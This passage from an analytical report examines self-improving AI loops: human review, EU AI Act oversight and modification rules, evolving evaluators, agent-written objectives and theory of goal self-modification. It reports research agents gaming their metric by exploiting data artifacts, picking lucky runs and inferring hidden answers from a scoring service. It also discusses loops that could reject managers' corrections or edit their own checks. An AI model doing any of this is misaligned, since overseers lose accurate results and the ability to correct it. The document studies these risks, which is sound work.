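One response is to let tests do most of the filtering. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, participants trained the best small language model they could under tight limits. According to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026), 47 of about 2,000 submissions became reviewed records, seven of them by an agent from Weco. The figures come from a talk by Weco's Zhengyao Jiang, so they are partly promotional, but they illustrate how a public leaderboard can reduce 2,000 candidates to a few dozen worth reviewing carefully.

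Removing human review is much harder when the work has no clear score. Anthropic chose the problem for its automated researcher because a test can grade the outcome. Most alignment research has no such outcome, so doing it without human reviewers would mostly mean relying on LLM judges.

People catch things that tests miss. Staff at NVIDIA kept an LLM judge's false flags out of the training data, and a human audit found that the grading prompt in Wahi's loop had been emptied.

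These individual cases don't show what share of harmful changes an ordinary reviewer catches, the number that would do most to settle the argument. That number may be hard to obtain. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective", or for when a person has recognised their own automation bias. A company could at least test its own reviewers by planting some harmful changes among the real ones and counting how many of the planted changes they reject.

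I think reviewing each change is worth the effort when changes are few, readable and hard to undo, or when they affect the tests or the agents' permissions. It is probably not worth it for a thousand small memory updates a week, where a fixed limit and a targeted sample would protect the shop better than an exhausted employee reviewing every update.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act ties human involvement to risk. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen or rank job applicants or serve as medical devices. The shop's support desk would probably not count as high-risk.

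The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These requirements cover the system's operation and decisions, but the article doesn't require a person to approve each update.

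This looks deliberate. For remote biometric identification, the same article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. So the legislators knew they could require case-by-case approval, and they did so for certain decisions but not for changes to the system.

A loop that changes a high-risk system every night could therefore comply with Article 14, provided that overseers can still understand and stop the system. Understanding it may be the harder requirement to meet. An overseer who learned the limitations of the January version may know little about those of the June version, so each accepted change could require new training.

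Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce as far as possible the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the input for later operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu). This covers a recruitment agent that learns from its own past shortlists. It is less clear whether it covers a rule that accepts changes for improving the wrong score, since the problem there begins with the choice of measure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally.

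### Changes approved in advance

Article 43 addresses cases where the system running is no longer the one that was approved. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For many systems, including recruitment tools, the provider carries out this check itself. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation.

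The Act thus allows a closed loop to keep changing a high-risk system without a new assessment each time, as long as the changes stay within limits that somebody has described and assessed in advance.

This could work well for simple settings. A provider might document that the loop can move the cut-off for a shortlist between two values and must pass a fixed test for discrimination each time. It is hard to see how it could work for a loop like AIDE², because nobody could have listed its five search strategies before the run that produced them. An assessor could hardly assess a description as broad as "the system will improve its own code". CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, so regulators will probably have to decide how vague a description can be.

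Small changes are also difficult to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, an HR department uses the vendor's controls to adjust the weights in a recruitment tool and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. Such changes may alter the tool's risks even though its code and training data stay the same, and a tuner could make them every week.

Many agents also run on general-purpose systems that have never had a conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare them with. CERRE adds that the Act's rule on who becomes responsible when a system takes on a high-risk purpose fits agents badly. The rule works when a company decides to use a chatbot for recruitment, but less well if an agent with access to the company's files starts comparing candidates without being told to.

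The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan along with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. Other changes may still need a new application.

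Such a plan would suit a loop that retrains a diagnostic model on new scans and accepts the result only if it passes an agreed test. If the loop could rewrite the test, the plan would no longer be suitable, because the regulator's approval depends on the test staying the same. A plan for a single product can also miss harm to other systems, as in the hospital example, where the vendor's update was within its plan but the damage appeared in somebody else's alarm.

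### When the EU rules apply

As of December 2026, the requirements of Articles 14 and 15 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the rule on substantial modification unchanged, and the new dates do not cover that rule's section. Even so, the rule can have little practical effect before those dates, because a conformity assessment checks the postponed requirements.

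If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Suppose a company releases a self-improving recruitment agent in 2027, before the December deadline. The agent stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, but its closed loop makes a small change every night. At some point in 2028, these changes may add up to a new design, and the company would then have to meet all the requirements. It would not know when that happened if nobody had read the changes.

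## Who sets the goal, and whether the loop may change it

A recruitment agent that changes a little every night can end up with a new design but the same purpose. People decided that it should find good candidates and wrote down what counts as good. A loop with enough access could change both the goal and the criteria.

In the invented support desk example, the managers want fair settlements at a cost the shop can afford, but they wrote only an average rating of 4.5 into the specification. They had left out the cost of refunds before any agent acted. The score and the acceptance rule are also distinct from the goal and the specification, and different people control them.

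| Part | Who controls it at the desk | If the tuner could rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The managers | It can't edit what they want, but its reports can influence them |
| Specification | The managers | A target of 4.0 would make the desk a success overnight |
| Score | The developer, who wrote the grader, and the customers, who supply the ratings | This week's number would no longer mean what last week's did |
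| Acceptance rule | The developer | Changes that lower the rating could stay |

A developer sets part of the goal for every shop that buys its support software if the software's default is to keep any change that raises the average score. The shop picks the target. Customers affect the score every week but can't add to what it measures. Other people have no influence, even when the results affect them. For example, if the shop raises prices to cover extra refunds, customers who never complain will pay part of the bill. In recruitment, rejected applicants have the most at stake and probably never see the score.

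Agents can also set goals for other agents, as the language model that wrote the judging criteria did in Yuksel and Sawaf's system. In a more ordinary case, a planning agent tells the responder to finish each conversation within five minutes. This may well help with simple questions, but it could make the responder abandon complicated ones. The limit is only a means to better service, and the responder can't tell from the instruction when to ignore it.

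### Correcting the action or questioning the aim

In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, the management theorist Argyris (1982) distinguishes single-loop learning from double-loop learning. A thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is an example of single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without evaluating the target. If it could also evaluate whether 68 was the right temperature, it would be capable of double-loop learning.

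By this definition, AIDE² is a single-loop learner. It rewrote large parts of an agent's code, but the grade used to decide which rewrites to keep stayed the same. A tuner that changed only one number, the desk's target rating, would be changing its goal. So the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it affects the goal.

Argyris thought organisations question their aims too rarely. He described a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another and believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial system would fix the problem. A year later some errors were gone, but the harder ones were hidden inside the new system. He also doubted that adding inspectors helps much, because a quality-control unit tends to have the same faults as the units it monitors. Graders that use the same model as the agents they grade have a similar weakness.

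This is a good reason to want loops that can reassess their targets. But the people at the newspaper could judge a target by the law, their readers' complaints or their own sense of what a newspaper is for. A loop has only the standards that somebody built into it or that its model learned in training.

### A metric fixed by people

Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers left the aim entirely to people. It concerned a problem that may arise when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that gets good results from the stronger model despite the faulty labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

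$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "weak" is the weak model's performance, "ceiling" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels, and "method" is what the strong model achieves with the method under test. If the weak model scored 60 percent and the ceiling were 80 percent, a method that reached 75 percent would recover 0.75 of the gap between them.

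Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 at best. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel, shared their findings on a forum, and recovered 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because the people tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers and see the score each time, so they chose methods using the same test that produced the 0.97. Results on other data are more informative. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas in Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

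Besides the metric, people gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction, which produced faster progress and a better final result than letting the agents choose their own. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas. But in earlier development runs, agents did worse when people prescribed their steps or gave them a list of specific ideas. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which an agent forms and tests hypotheses unattended while people can adjust the benchmark and the prompts.

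The agents also gamed the metric. Some of their methods relied on accidental patterns in the data instead of the weak model's labels. Agents selected runs that scored well by chance, and they used the scoring service's replies to work out some of the hidden answers. On the coding problems, they ran the programs to see which were correct. Nobody on the team had predicted any of this, and when the researchers blocked some of the tricks, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict.

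These agents cheated by running code to find out whether it worked. That is normally an excellent test, but the experiment was about learning from a weak supervisor, and running the code bypassed the supervisor. The formula doesn't include that purpose. The researchers recognised the trick because they knew what the number was meant to measure.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in such research is shifting from having ideas and running experiments to designing evaluations. If they are right, automating the search makes the people who choose the metric more important, because nine agents will be looking for its flaws continuously.

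### An evaluator that improves with the agents

A fixed evaluator can become less useful as agents improve. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report that their long searches stalled under a fixed test because all the good candidates eventually looked alike. Their Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators improve along with the agents. It is named after the biological theory that species have to keep evolving because their competitors do.

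Each version in the system's archive is a workspace that contains agents for the task, evaluators and an agent that can edit all of them. For example, one agent writes scientific papers and another reviews them. The search runs in periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades every paper, so the standard doesn't change. Meanwhile, the search produces candidate reviewers and tests them on an anchor, here a fixed set of papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. A candidate can replace the current reviewer only between epochs, and only if it does better on the anchor.

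The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy:

$$B = \text{5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

$S$ and $F$ are the numbers of right and wrong verdicts, and the Beta distribution describes which true accuracies are plausible given those results. A short lucky streak is not enough for a rival to replace the reviewer. A rival with 9 right out of 10 gets a $B$ of about 0.64, while a reviewer with 80 right out of 100 gets about 0.73 and keeps its place.

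When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. Otherwise, a writer that scored well with a lenient reviewer could outrank one that scored well with a strict reviewer. In a control run that kept the old scores, a new reviewer barely changed the ranking.

Erasing scores takes a lot of extra computation because the system has to grade old work again. To limit the regrading, each epoch is longer than the last. If the reviewer can change only after evaluations 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most 1,023 extra ones. Regrading everything after every evaluation would take about half a million.

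The table compares the best agents from this search with those from a similar search that kept its evaluator fixed.

| Task | What scored the result | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | Held-out tests | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | Held-out tests | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
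| Olympiad proofs | Three AI graders, out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The DeepSWE result is the most convincing of these because executable tests scored it and the difference is fairly large. It also shows that a second evaluator can help even where good tests exist, because the evolving evaluator in the coding searches was a code reviewer that worked alongside the tests.

The papers are harder to judge because no human reviewer saw them. One of the four AI reviewers came from the evolving search itself, although the other three also accepted more of the search's papers. The fixed reviewer seems to have been one that accepted only 1 percent of the papers written under it, and a reviewer that rejects nearly everything gives a search little feedback to improve on. A better fixed reviewer might have narrowed the gap. On the proofs, the difference is within the noise, and a hand-designed prover earned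 full marks more often, at 55.0 percent against 48.3.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* also describes a deliberate change to what the search rewarded. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, so the researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the papers in the human dataset and 29 to 31 percent of the AI papers, and it agreed with the known decisions 80 percent of the time. Nobody established that the two sets of papers were equally good, so the similar rates don't show that the reviewer treated them equally.

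The anchor alone would not have favoured this reviewer, because being stricter made it less accurate there. People decided that leniency towards AI papers was a fault and added an objective to correct it. The system's score could change during the search, but people still controlled the goal and the rules for replacing an evaluator.

### Goals that agents write

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system for designing things such as drugs and materials in which agents write new objectives. Scientists rarely know every relevant objective at the start, and an optimiser with an incomplete list will exploit the gaps.

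In one search for antibiotics, people asked for molecules that would kill the bacterium *E. coli*, have low toxicity and differ from known drugs. With only these objectives, the optimiser found molecules with high predicted activity but poor prospects as medicines. In SAGA's automatic mode, one agent identified this trade-off. A second proposed further objectives, including metabolic stability (how easily the body breaks a molecule down). A third turned the objectives into scoring code, and the search continued with the new scores. Scientists can also comment on the results or help choose the objectives.

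*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this arrangement with two separate functions, which give:

$$x^*(\lambda) = \arg\max_x \Psi(x, \lambda), \qquad \text{choose } \lambda \text{ to raise } \Phi(\lambda, x^*(\lambda))$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the objectives that the agents may revise, and $\Psi$ is the score that molecule $x$ gets under them. The function $\Phi$ is an outside evaluation, such as a laboratory experiment or a broader goal. If the agents could also rewrite $\Phi$, they could approve any $\lambda$.

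Most of the molecules that SAGA scored highly did not do well in the laboratory. Of the 28 top-ranked molecules that the researchers made, four strongly inhibited *E. coli*, with the help of a substance that weakens the bacterium's outer membrane. Only one of the four showed minimal toxicity to human cells at the concentration needed to inhibit the bacterium. That is still a useful start for a new antibiotic. But all 28 came from SAGA, so the experiment doesn't show that molecules designed with fixed objectives would have done worse.

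SAGA's agents choose intermediate objectives to serve a goal that people set. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) had more freedom. It could refine or replace a task that a user supplied, and it chose its own if nobody supplied one. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. It sometimes forgot that it had finished a task and chose it again. When users asked for more novelty, it adjusted its next choice but did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

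This agent ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and better memory would probably fix the repetition. Nachkov and colleagues point out that the tasks it set itself are common in training data, and that its choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) similarly finds that agents without an outside objective show habits specific to each model rather than exploring at random. An agent's self-chosen goals therefore reflect the people who trained the model and wrote its prompt, even if none of them decided on those goals.

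### Whether the old goal or the new one is the judge

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that could rewrite its own goal would choose to. The answer depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the change.

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward of 1 for each win. A bug lets it replace this goal with one that gives a reward of 1 whatever the result. The agent now wins 60 percent of its games, but would win only 10 percent if winning no longer affected its reward. It should refuse the change if it uses the old goal to decide, because its average reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.1 a game. If it uses the new goal, it should accept, because it would earn 1 every game.

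An agent that judges each future step by the goal it will have then can always do best by adopting a goal that gives every outcome the top score. Judging every step by the present goal, as in the later remedy for reward tampering, removes this incentive. But if the agent doesn't realise that a new goal will change its later behaviour, it is indifferent to such changes and may make a disastrous one by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent uses its present goal and foresees how a new one would change its behaviour, any change it makes will be harmless by the standard of its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a weaker result, for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

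This protection extends to bad goals, as with the agent that avoided its user and kept gathering rocks. If designers meant an agent's goal to improve as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent has a reason to stop learning.

The proof also assumes that the agent always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax this by letting each choice fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the value lost from step $t$ onwards is

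$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later results count for less, and each step is worth at most 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss starts at 0.01 out of a maximum of 10, passes 1 at step 45, and reaches the full 10 at step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A modification that will be ruinous in 66 steps looks almost harmless today, so an agent that tolerates small errors may accept it.

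A slightly wrong goal does much less damage in this model. If the agent plans perfectly but its goal is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2, however long it runs. These losses are worst cases. Language-model agents do not calculate such sums, and the model assumes nobody outside the agent ever corrects it.

### Why the criterion has to be outside the loop

The support desk's managers would face the same problem if they noticed how much the refunds were costing. Suppose they want a new score that subtracts 0.1 from the average rating for every extra $1,000 a week spent on claims an employee would have refused. The $50 limit would still score 4.10, but the $100 limit would fall from 4.22 to 3.98.

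Adopting the new score would restore the $50 limit, which would lower the rating by 0.12 under the old score and raise it by 0.12 under the new one. A loop that judges the change by the old score will therefore reject the managers' correction. If the loop instead judges each proposed score by that score's own standard, it will accept the correction, but it will also accept a worthless score that gives every week a perfect 5. The managers can tell the two apart because they compare each score with what they want the desk to do.

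So revising a goal sensibly requires a criterion other than the two candidates. If the loop can rewrite that criterion too, passing it no longer means much. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a revised goal is corrupt, and that a check passes 95 percent of sound goals and 20 percent of corrupt ones. After a pass, the chance of corruption is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 0.023$$

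or about 2 percent. If a corrupt loop can edit the check until its own goal passes as often as a sound one would, the chance after a pass is still 10 percent. The check might be perfectly good at that moment, since nothing forces the loop to abuse its access. But nobody can learn this from the result. At least one criterion therefore has to stay out of the loop's reach.

### Objections to the argument

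One objection is that this criterion need not involve a person. SAGA's molecules were tested on bacteria in a dish, and no agent's assessment could change whether the bacteria died. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a system that improves both an agent and its evaluator during a single task, without labelled answers or benchmark scores. The evaluator opens files and inspects the state of applications to check whether the agent has completed the task.

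On 600 office tasks, the system completed 37.0 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single attempt and 31.2 percent for choosing the best of six attempts. With a fixed evaluator, it completed 35.4 percent, so letting the evaluator evolve added only 1.6 percentage points, which could be noise. A reference system reached 42.6 percent, but it used the benchmark's own scores while it worked, which amounts to having an answer key.

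This is good evidence that a loop can improve its own checking without an anchor. It isn't a counterexample to the argument, because the system could not edit the task's requirements, the instructions for its reviewer or the acceptance rules. It also lost everything it had learned after each task, so a bad evaluator could last only a few rounds. The experiment suggests the part outside the loop can be quite small, perhaps a clear request and a few fixed rules.

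A laboratory test can show whether a molecule kills *E. coli*, but not how much toxicity is acceptable in return. If the loop sets that limit without human input, it has set part of the goal.

A more serious objection is that an anchor limits what counts as better. If human reviewers misjudged 20 of the 100 papers in an anchor, a perfect reviewer would agree with the anchor on 80 papers, while one that reproduced every human mistake would agree on all 100. A rule that rewards agreement would therefore choose the imitator. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose using the anchor as a guardrail instead of a target. For example, a system could accept any reviewer that agrees with at least 75 of the decisions, then choose among those by another objective. The perfect reviewer would then qualify, but somebody would have to choose the other objective.

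An anchor can also become less reliable with reuse, like any held-out test in a loop. Longer epochs reduce this risk because they allow fewer replacements, though each replacement may still involve many rivals.

The last objection is that the fixed goal may be wrong. This is a strong argument against a goal that nobody can change, but people can still revise a goal that is outside the loop's control. The tuner at the support desk could report that refund costs have doubled and propose a new score, which the managers could accept or reject. This would give the shop most of the benefit of double-loop learning while requiring only an occasional human decision.

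The managers would still depend on the loop for much of what they know about the desk. Argyris observed that employees under pressure from a measurement system may withhold information or send doctored figures upward. A loop can mislead managers without any such motive, since a grader that leaves out refund costs will make the desk's results look too good every week. The managers should also read some conversations themselves and check the shop's accounts, which the tuner can't edit.

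Keeping the criterion outside the loop does not settle who should control the criterion. Suppose the managers want the desk to save money by making refunds so tedious to claim that customers give up. Every change could pass their criterion, and the loop would be working as they intended. The customers' only recourse would be something the managers don't control, such as consumer law or a competing shop.
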